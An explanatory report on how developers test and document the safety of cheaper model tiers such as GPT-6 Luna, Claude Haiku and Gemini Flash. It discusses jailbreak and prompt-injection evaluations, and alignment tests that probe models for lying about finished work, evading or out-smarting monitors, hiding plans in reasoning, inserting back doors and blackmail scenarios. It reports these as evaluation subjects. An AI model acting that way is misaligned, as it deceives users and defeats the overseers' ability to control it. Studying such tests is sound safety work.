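# Safety reporting on small, mini and flash AI models

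## What smaller model tiers and their safety documents are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are sold in families. Each model in a family is a tier with its own price. The flagship is the most capable model on general sale, and one or more cheaper, faster tiers sit below it. The small tiers include OpenAI's mini, nano and Luna models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and Google's Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite. Developers also publish safety documents that describe the tests they ran on their models and the protections they added. These documents are often mostly about the flagship, although far more people may use a small tier.

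### Why developers sell tiers

Price is the main reason to use a smaller model, and speed comes second. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word, and they charge more for output, the text a model generates, than for input, the text it is given. In late September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, against $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest tier. A customer-service exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 3.5 cents on Astra and a hundredth of that on Luna, so a firm with a million such exchanges a month would pay $35,000 on Astra or $350 on Luna.

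Most firms don't need a flagship model to sort complaints into categories. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions among the jobs that lower prices make affordable. Anthropic's October 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, recommended the small model for chat assistants, customer service and pair programming, where users notice a delay. It also described how the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 can break a problem into steps and hand the subtasks to several Haiku 4.5s working in parallel. A customer who picks the larger model may therefore get much of the work from the smaller one.

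OpenAI's current tier names date from June 2026, when its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as the middle tier and Luna as the fast, cheap one. The number in a model's name marks its generation, while the other names stand for "durable capability tiers" that OpenAI can update at different times. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Luna reached ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's products for office tasks and programming, on September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. The November release, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, did not update Luna. Astra now ranks above Sol, which was the flagship in GPT-5.6 but is a middle tier in GPT-6.

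The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI's prices come from its enterprise rate card at the end of October 2026, before GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's is the launch price of Haiku 4.5. The table gives only tier names for Google.

| Developer | Tier | Place in the family | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Middle | $2.00 | $10.00 |
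| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Middle | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | Small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | Small, previous generation | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Google | Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash-Lite | Small | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output when OpenAI previewed it in June. By late September, its successor cost a tenth of that or less.

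### How a small tier is made

The most direct way to make a model cheaper is to give it fewer parameters, the numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. Generating each token requires arithmetic with a large share of them, so a smaller model generates text faster and needs less hardware. It also has less room for rare facts and unusual skills.

Developers can recover some of the loss through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a small "student". The student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. In a simpler version, the teacher writes answers and the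 student is trained on them as ordinary text. Either way, the student copies the teacher only on material the developer chose. If that material contains few attempts to extract dangerous advice, the teacher's caution in such conversations may carry over poorly, and the developer has to supply it through separate safety training.

A third saving comes from shortening the long chain of thought that many current models write out before they answer. This matters for safety because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that reasoning helps models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around them. However, more reasoning time does not make a small model equivalent to a large one.

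Developers usually keep parameter counts and distillation recipes private, and what they disclose is general. OpenAI stated that the reasoning models in GPT-5, including mini and nano, all learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. It gave every GPT-5 model the same style of safety training, which aims for a safe answer rather than the flat refusal that older training aimed for. Tasneem Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models* that, according to OpenAI, the next-generation models Sol and Luna use similar training methods.

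Models trained in similar ways can still behave differently, as OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show. Without web access, the larger reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, got 55% right and 40% wrong. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, which implies that it declined to answer about half of the questions. OpenAI's previous small model, o4-mini, got a similar share right (24%) but guessed at nearly all the other questions and got 75% wrong. The small models' similar accuracy seems to reflect their size, and the difference in how often they guessed seems to reflect their training. A reader could not have worked out gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate from the larger model's.

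A smaller model can do better than larger ones on safety tests. In Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which uses simulated conversations to probe for bad conduct, Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate of misaligned behaviour than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

Tiers can also differ in their protections outside the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check an answer for cyber or biological misuse as the model writes it, and reviews of an account's wider activity. In higher-risk cases, a larger reasoning model may examine the conversation while the answer is paused. The exact arrangement varies by model, so Luna and Sol users may encounter different filters.

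### Who uses small tiers

ChatGPT is the clearest case, because OpenAI chooses the model for people who do not pay. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an automatic router sent each question to a fast model or a reasoning model, and mini versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. That December, OpenAI stopped the automatic switch to reasoning for users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. GPT-5.6 changed little for these users in its first months. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that in July they could use Terra inside Work and Codex, but their ordinary chats stayed on an older model.

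On August 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users that week. Unlimited text chats would follow a week later, along with a Think button that gives Luna more time on hard questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* described Luna as the default for all users, but Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. The article also reasonably pointed out that several lawsuits blame heavy chatbot use for harm to vulnerable people, and that ending the daily limit widens that exposure.

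OpenAI said in its August announcement that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. That figure includes paying customers, so it is an upper limit on Luna's audience. OpenAI did not break the number down by plan, but if half of those people were on Free or Go, Luna would be the default for 500 million.

The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer have any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models, because the Think button only lets Luna reason for longer. OpenAI replied that Luna is a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. OpenAI's figures support both sides. On financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. Free users got a more accurate model than before, but on these questions it still gave faulty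 answers about a fifth more often than Sol, the model paying customers had.

GPT-5.6 Luna was the default model for two months. On October 8, OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers moved to GPT-6 Sol.

People also use small tiers through other companies' products. In August, Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo quietly adds GPT-5.6 Luna and makes it the default option* that DuckDuckGo had made Luna the default free model in its Duck.ai chat, which requires no sign-in. OpenAI presumably has little account activity to review there, so safety depends more on the model's own training.

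### The documents and the tests in them

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their main safety results in a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards of a released model. Google publishes a shorter equivalent called a model card. A technical report is a longer, research-style document that describes how a developer built a model family and how well it performs, with safety as one subject among several. An addendum extends an earlier card to cover a new version or variant.

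Addenda matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. Each dated version is a snapshot, and two can be in use at once. For example, the GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tuned for everyday chat in August was a different version from the one in Work and Codex. OpenAI pointed to a system card for the safety tests behind that update. In October it published a 24-page safety report on the new chat versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). A single card can also cover many models, as the GPT-5 card does for six, from gpt-5-thinking-pro down to gpt-5-thinking-nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 has its own card.

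These documents report a few kinds of tests, and the GPT-5 card has examples of each. Harmful-content tests ask the model for material that the developer forbids, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. A second model grades the answers, and OpenAI reports the share that do not break its policy as a score named not_unsafe. Jailbreak tests make the same sort of request but add a trick meant to get past the model's refusals. Prompt-injection tests check whether the model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a tool's output, which the model reads while working for someone else. Tests for factual errors, which developers often call hallucinations, either compare answers with a known key or break a long answer into single claims and check each one.

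Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The developer compares the results with thresholds in its own safety framework. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology is that a model can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company treated gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met this threshold. Developers can most easily argue that a weaker model needs less testing when the tests are for dangerous capabilities. Alignment tests check whether the model itself deceives users, cheats on tasks or acts against instructions. In one such test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and counted how often the model answered as though it had seen them. Its earlier model o3 did so 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking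 did so 9% of the time.

Coverage of the small tiers varies from test to test, even within one card. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5 card focuses primarily on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, with evaluations of the other models in an appendix. In the main text, the SimpleQA results include mini and nano reasoning models, but the jailbreak and deception tables do not. OpenAI did not rerun the safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies. That inference is reasonable when the two are the same model and one just gets more computing time, but a mini model has different parameters, so the flagship's results are weaker evidence about it. Anyone who relies on Luna, Haiku or Flash therefore needs to know, for each kind of test, whether the developer reports results for the small tier itself or only for the flagship.

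## Which safety tests each developer reports for its smaller tiers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test their small tiers for harmful content. Coverage of other risks varies by company and sometimes between releases. Anthropic reports alignment tests on Haiku. OpenAI reported none for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, then six for GPT-6 Luna in September. For dangerous capabilities, Google's Flash and Flash-Lite cards refer to tests on a larger Gemini model. All the outside evaluators' results in OpenAI's 2026 cards are for the strongest model.

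### Where the results appear

The most thorough format is a system card for the small model alone. OpenAI (2025) published one for o3-mini in January 2025, with results on harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias. Outside testers also tried to get unsafe answers from the model, and in one exercise they compared it with two larger models. The chapter on dangerous capabilities lists ten tests for chemical and biological threats, several of which used human participants. In one, 46 biology experts compared the model's answers with those of other experts. In another, seven experts spent a week answering questions with the model's help. Ten radiological and nuclear specialists also held 123 conversations with a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse.

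This much testing made sense because OpenAI had not yet released the full o3, the larger model of the same generation, which came out in April 2025. o3-mini was also near the frontier. In the expert comparisons, a version without its safety training did better than o1, OpenAI's larger reasoning model at the time. However, the card has no alignment tests. It also has no prompt-injection test, although OpenAI planned to let o3-mini search the web. OpenAI expected the model to be safe for that use because it had done well on tests of jailbreaks and instruction hierarchy (whether a model puts a developer's rules above a user's request). The outside testers worked with a near-final version of the model, but OpenAI judged that their findings still held for the version it launched.

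Claude Haiku 4.5 has its own card too, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the model's safeguards, its safety when it works as an agent, its alignment and its potential to help produce dangerous weapons. The card also covers reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task, and the model's possible welfare.

That card omits full results from a set of extreme scenarios that give a model the chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's explanation. Haiku 4.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation. Anthropic had the same problem with the larger Sonnet 4.5, so the omission has little to do with the model's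 size.

Anthropic released its current small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on October 7, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026), and this model also has its own card. Anthropic (2026) also summarizes each card on a web page called the Transparency Hub. The entries for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all refer readers to section 8 of the model's card for capabilities, so the small tier's card seems to follow the same outline as the others.

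OpenAI has moved away from separate cards. In April 2025 it reported results for o3 and o4-mini in one card. In August it put most of its results for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 in an appendix. GPT-5.6 has one card for the whole family, and many of its tables have columns for Terra and Luna next to Sol's. This format makes it easiest to compare tiers, because the small models' scores are on the same line as the flagship's.

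With GPT-6, OpenAI went back to covering its smaller models in an appendix. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and OpenAI added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. It is long for an appendix, with 14 tables and 29 figures for the two models, compared with 22 tables and 56 figures in the chapters on Astra. However, it is hard to use alone, because readers need the main text for descriptions of most tests and the GPT-5.6 card for Luna's safeguards, which OpenAI carried over.

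Google DeepMind publishes a short model card for each small tier and leaves much of the detail to other documents. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 series for more information. For known limitations and acceptable use, the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which refers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. A customer therefore has to open four cards to get the full list of limitations for the newest of these models. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* card refers to the card for a flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, for limitations, acceptable use and the method of evaluation.

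References like these avoid repetition and do no harm if nothing has changed, but they make it harder to tell which statements Google rechecked for the new model.

### Coverage by document

The table shows whether each developer tested the small tier directly, inferred the result from a sibling model, or reported no result. A dash marks a cell left open. A test of either jailbreaks or prompt injection counts under "Attacks".

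| Small tier | Developer | Harmful content | Attacks | Factual errors | Dangerous capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | OpenAI | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself | Not reported |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | OpenAI | Tested itself | – | Tested itself | – | Not reported in main text |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself; top cyber level inferred from a sibling | Not reported |
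| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself | Tested itself; top biology level inferred from a sibling | Tested itself |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Tested itself | Tested itself | – | Tested itself | Tested itself |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Tested itself | Tested itself | – | Tested itself; higher levels partly inferred from siblings | Tested itself |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | Tested itself | – | – | Inferred from a sibling | – |
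| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google DeepMind | Tested itself | – | – | Inferred from a sibling | – |

Harmful content is the only test category that every developer reports for its smaller tiers. These tests take few resources to run, and they cover requests that a generally available model gets every day. Google also has specialists from outside the team that built the model attack it manually. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that these specialists compared the new model with the previous Flash-Lite on Google's content policies, and with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems those policies do not cover.

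Most of the inferred results are in the column for dangerous capabilities. Developers reason that if a larger model stays below a threshold, and the smaller model is weaker at the relevant skills, the smaller model should stay below it too. The second premise can be wrong, because a small model can be worse overall but better at a particular skill. For example, Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 predicted some properties of RNA sequences better than Claude Opus 5 did.

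OpenAI ran four biology tests related to its High threshold on GPT-6 Luna, which scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical, the level above High, OpenAI decided that Luna did not need the separate Critical tests. This comparison is a better reason to skip those tests than price or size alone, but it assumes that the four easier tests measure the same skills as the Critical tests.

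Google DeepMind infers the risks of some smaller models from evaluations of larger ones, sometimes from an earlier version. For Gemini 3 Flash, it refers to an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro Preview under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it refers to the same kind of evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates to February 2026 and describes as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. A newer small model can catch up with an older large one, so the inference gets weaker as the gap between versions grows.

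The argument hardly works for alignment, because a smaller model can also lie about finished work or ignore an instruction. Anthropic wrote that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk, so it assessed the risk for Haiku 5.5 directly. One test checked whether the model could secretly do damage during an assigned job, such as adding a back door to a computer system, while an automatic monitor watched its work.

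### The GPT-5.6 card, tier by tier

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026, covers Sol, Terra and Luna unevenly. The table lists tests for which OpenAI's written findings or table columns make clear which models were covered.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for harmful content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests that include an image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
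| Avoiding damage to a user's files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual errors in chats that users had flagged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology tests for the High threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking puzzles and exploit writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control over written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
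| Simulated deployment | Yes | No | No |
| How well a monitor can read the model's reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded | Yes | No | No |
| Long search for flaws in widely used software | Yes | No | No |
| Named outside evaluators | Yes | No | No |

Most of the tests that cover all three tiers use a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader, so once OpenAI has built one, running it on another model takes little work. The tests limited to Sol take more work because they require a simulated computer system, days of computing, or people from another organisation.

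Simulated deployment is probably the most important test missing for Luna. For this test, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. It removes the last answer from each, has the new model write a replacement, and uses automatic graders to count the answers that break a rule. Because the conversations are close to a random sample, OpenAI can use the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. For Sol, it forecast about 8.6 breaches of its harassment policy per 100,000 answers.

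OpenAI built the other content test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The July card therefore shows how Luna handles hard cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI said it used the forecasting method only on Sol because it was still expanding the method's use. A month later, it made Luna the default for free users, so most of them got a model without a forecast.

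OpenAI ran the simulation in two other forms, again only with Sol. One looked for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The other used records of OpenAI's own staff working with coding agents, with another model simulating the computer system's responses so that no real system could be damaged. In this second form, Sol went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did. The card does not show whether Terra and Luna do the same.

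The test of control over written reasoning covers Sol and Terra. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. A low score is good because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot hide a bad plan from a monitor that reads the reasoning. Sol had more control than GPT-5.5, while Terra had about as little as earlier models.

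OpenAI did not publish a measurement for Luna. Sol and Terra came out differently, so Sol's result is a poor guide to Luna's. Luna might have even less control than Terra, which would be reassuring, but that is a guess. OpenAI left Luna out again in September and said only that this was in line with previous system cards.

Five outside organisations evaluated Sol before its release, but OpenAI reports no results from any of them for Terra or Luna. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested Sol's knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked at hacking, sabotage of safety research and how easily monitors can follow the model. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, studied Sol's ability to do AI research, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception.

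For biology and hacking, focusing on the strongest model is a sensible use of scarce time, since that model sets the upper limit of what the family can do. Sabotage and deception are different, for the reason Anthropic gave about Haiku. Outside evaluators also matter most where a company has an interest in the answer, as it does when it gives its small tier to hundreds of millions of people.

The tiers also differ in their protections. Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer. Luna relies on an updated version of an older classifier, and all three tiers share a second-stage monitor. OpenAI published detection rates only for the monitoring system as a whole, so it is unclear whether the 94.8% rate for biology holds for Luna's version. OpenAI's worked example of an attack on the safeguards used Sol.

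### Counting evaluations

The number of separate evaluations is a better measure of coverage than page count, because one chart may cover seven models and a long passage may describe a single test. In the GPT-5.6 card, about 18 evaluations clearly cover all three tiers (Sol, Terra and Luna). At least 14 cover Sol but not Luna: three simulated deployments, three other tests of the model's reasoning, the long search for software flaws, and seven evaluations by outside organisations. Terra has one more evaluation than Luna, the test of control over written reasoning.

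The true gap may be larger, because OpenAI mentions only some of the tiers in its written findings for several other tests. Of the five tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, OpenAI mentions Terra in its findings for three and Luna in none, although it concluded that all three models fall below its High threshold.

The appendix to the GPT-6 card covers the models more evenly. It reports 39 evaluations for GPT-6 Sol and about 30 for GPT-6 Luna, counting the variants of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, as one. Luna has no results for the simulated deployment, four tests of whether the model can control its reasoning or evade a monitor, or the four biology tests for the Critical level. The appendix includes no results from outside evaluators for either model, whereas the chapters on Astra include work by SecureBio and Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks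 on AI models.

The improvement is clearest in alignment. OpenAI ran six of the seven alignment tests in the appendix on GPT-6 Luna. The tests check, among other things, whether a model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command, misreports its work on a coding task, or invents results when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Luna as a comparison in most of these tests, so alignment scores for the older model appeared 11 weeks after its own card, when it had already been the free default in ChatGPT for more than a month.

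The difference is larger for deception tests in the GPT-5 card, whose main text reports four for gpt-5-thinking and none for mini or nano. Factual tests covered more of the models, and OpenAI checked the accuracy of long answers from both small reasoning models, with and without web access.

Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical knowledge with automated tests only, skipping those with human experts and participants, because the model is not at the frontier. Its summary still mentions four automated tests for the lower of the two weapons thresholds, one more than for the larger Sonnet 5.5. Automated tests show what a model knows, but they are worse at showing whether a person with little training could use that knowledge, which is what the lower threshold is about.

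The difference between tiers is wider for AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 draws on outside testing and on internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own work. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reasoned that the model had not crossed the threshold because Opus 5.5 had not and Haiku is much less capable.

Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 extensively against attacks, which fits its recommendation of the model for browser use, where it will read pages written by strangers. It ran two prompt-injection evaluations. In one, an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models made 200 attempts at each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Two further tests gave Haiku harmful requests as an agent, one with 61 forbidden coding requests and the other with 112 harmful tasks on a computer.

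### Outside transparency indices

Outside scorecards reveal little about these differences. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. Its first edition applied 100 indicators to ten developers and assessed each on a single flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI, Claude 2 for Anthropic and PaLM 2 for Google. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades whole companies.

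Neither approach produces a separate score for Luna, Haiku or Flash-Lite. This keeps the work manageable, as a company may release a dozen models in a year, but a developer gains little in these rankings from testing its small tier thoroughly. Under a method that covers only the flagship, Anthropic would get no credit for Haiku's separate card, and OpenAI's score would not drop if it left Luna out of a test.

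## Harmful-content, jailbreak and factual-error scores for small tiers

Small tiers refuse plainly harmful requests about as well as their flagships, and in several of OpenAI's tests they do better. But they answer fewer factual questions correctly, and GPT-6 Luna is much easier to trick than GPT-6 Astra. Developers usually report these results as scores between 0 and 1, which depend heavily on the questions they chose.

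### How developers make a safety score

OpenAI starts with a set of prompts for each kind of forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with a violent crime. It runs them through the model with the outside filters switched off, so that the score reflects the model's own training. A second model then grades each answer against OpenAI's policy for that category, which gives the not_unsafe score:

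not_unsafe = answers that do not break the policy ÷ all answers graded

If 6 of 100 answers break the policy, the harmful-content score is 0.94. A refusal passes, and so does a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. A model that refused everything would score 1, so developers often test harmless requests too and report the share the model answered. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 1 on its standard harmful requests and 0.92 for answering harmless ones.

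A mild breach lowers a harmful-content score as much as a serious one. For example, gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, scored lower than GPT-4o on requests for exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the breaches to be of low severity.

Some categories also contain few prompts. In April 2025, o4-mini scored 0.93 in the extremist propaganda category, while the larger o3 scored a perfect 1 (OpenAI, 2025). The category had only 30 prompts, so the difference came from two answers.

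### Harder questions and changing yardsticks

GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini all scored 1 on OpenAI's standard set, so it could not distinguish between them. On a harder set, they scored 0.80, 0.93 and 0.90. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the standard set was no longer useful for measuring small changes and that it planned to stop publishing it. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, resembles real ChatGPT conversations, with several languages and many turns.

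How safe a model appears can depend on the test questions. For threatening hate speech, o4-mini scored 0.99 on the standard set and 0.82 on the harder one, both in April 2025 (higher is safer). It scored 0.724 on Production Benchmarks.

Scores from different cards are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, OpenAI scored o3-mini against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt, and the model got 0.73. Three months later o4-mini got 0.96, but OpenAI now reported the plain share of safe answers, so the higher score is weak evidence that small models had become harder to trick.

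A single model's scores can also change from one card to the next. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 20% right and 79% wrong in April's card, then 24% right and 75% wrong in August's. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models. Each score also applies to only one snapshot of a model, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* has its own sections on harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each grade against their own policies. The most reliable comparison is between models that a developer tested together for the same card.

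### From o3-mini to GPT-5 mini and nano

OpenAI compared o3-mini mainly with o1-mini, the previous small reasoning model, and with the general-purpose GPT-4o. On StrongReject, o3-mini scored 0.73, about the same as o1-mini's 0.72 and far above GPT-4o's 0.37. Unlike GPT-4o, the two small models reason before they answer, so reasoning probably affected these scores more than size did.

o3-mini had mixed results against o1, the larger reasoning model. Outside testers who compared anonymous answers found o3-mini safer in 51.9% of match-ups, which is a tie given the margin of error. In a public jailbreak contest run by Gray Swan, however, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, nearly twice the 1.9% rate against o1.

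The April 2025 card allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 together. These are some of OpenAI's results:

| Test | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, safe answers | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks written by people, safe answers | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| StrongReject, safe answers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| System message against developer message, correct choice | 0.68 | 0.86 |
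| Maths tutor keeps the answer secret | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| SimpleQA, right answers | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| PersonQA (facts about people), right answers | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| PersonQA, wrong answers | 0.48 | 0.33 |

o4-mini and o3 are nearly equal on harmful content and jailbreaks, but the gap is much wider on instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message above anything a developer or user writes. In the tutor test, the system message tells the model not to reveal the solution to a maths problem, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. o4-mini gave the solution away 31% of the time, compared with 9% for o3. OpenAI commented that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions. This matters to a school or shop that builds a product on a small tier, because it relies on the model to keep to rules that customers may try to get round.

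OpenAI's appendix on the smaller GPT-5 models covers the standard content set, Production Benchmarks, StrongReject and requests that include an image. The main text also compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the larger gpt-5-thinking on dangerous biology requests, and the smaller model scored slightly higher on both sets of prompts. The scores were 0.936 and 0.921 on prompts from specialists with relevant PhDs, and 0.968 and 0.957 on adversarial prompts taken from real use.

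OpenAI did not explain why the mini model did better. Its training may have made it more cautious. It may also have lacked the information to give a dangerous answer, which would make it safe for now but would be little evidence of how well it recognises harmful requests.

### GPT-5.6 on harmful content

The next table shows OpenAI's July 2026 scores for the three GPT-5.6 tiers and the previous model, GPT-5.5. In the last three rows, another model plays a user over a long conversation and adapts to the replies. A grader checks every reply in those rows, but only the last reply in the others.

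| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Hate and harassment | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Sexual content | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
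| Sexual content involving minors | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Long conversations: mental health | 0.820 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.957 |
| Long conversations: self-harm | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |

Luna scores better than Sol, the flagship, in six of the first eight categories, and Terra does in seven, though many of the differences are tiny. The small tiers' largest advantage is in long conversations about self-harm, where Sol broke the policy in 14.4% of replies, Luna in 9.5% and Terra in 5.3%. These are deliberately hard cases.

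Gore, which covers graphic descriptions for their own sake but not help with violence, is the clear exception. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-5.6 models did worse here than earlier ones, and noted that ChatGPT adds limits on gore for users believed to be under 18. The published gore scores are all consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If that is the size of the set, GPT-5.5 failed 13 prompts, Sol 19, Terra 26 and Luna 27. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Luna is too large to dismiss as chance, but the eight-prompt gap between Sol and Luna is less certain to be real.

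OpenAI tests biology requests separately because it treats all three tiers as potentially able to help with a biological weapon. "Dual use" means work with both legitimate and dangerous applications. The bottom row gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
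| Dual use, safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Harmless, answered | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

OpenAI admitted "a slight safety regression relative to GPT-5.5". On severe requests, the failure rate rose from 4.2% to 5.7% for Sol, 5.0% for Terra and 5.4% for Luna. In exchange, Luna and Sol refused about 1% of harmless biology requests, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. This greatly benefits students and researchers, and safety declined by about the same amount in every tier. However, the refusals trained into the model matter more for Luna, because it lacks the newer classifiers that monitor Sol and Terra's output during generation.

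### Prompt injection in GPT-5.6

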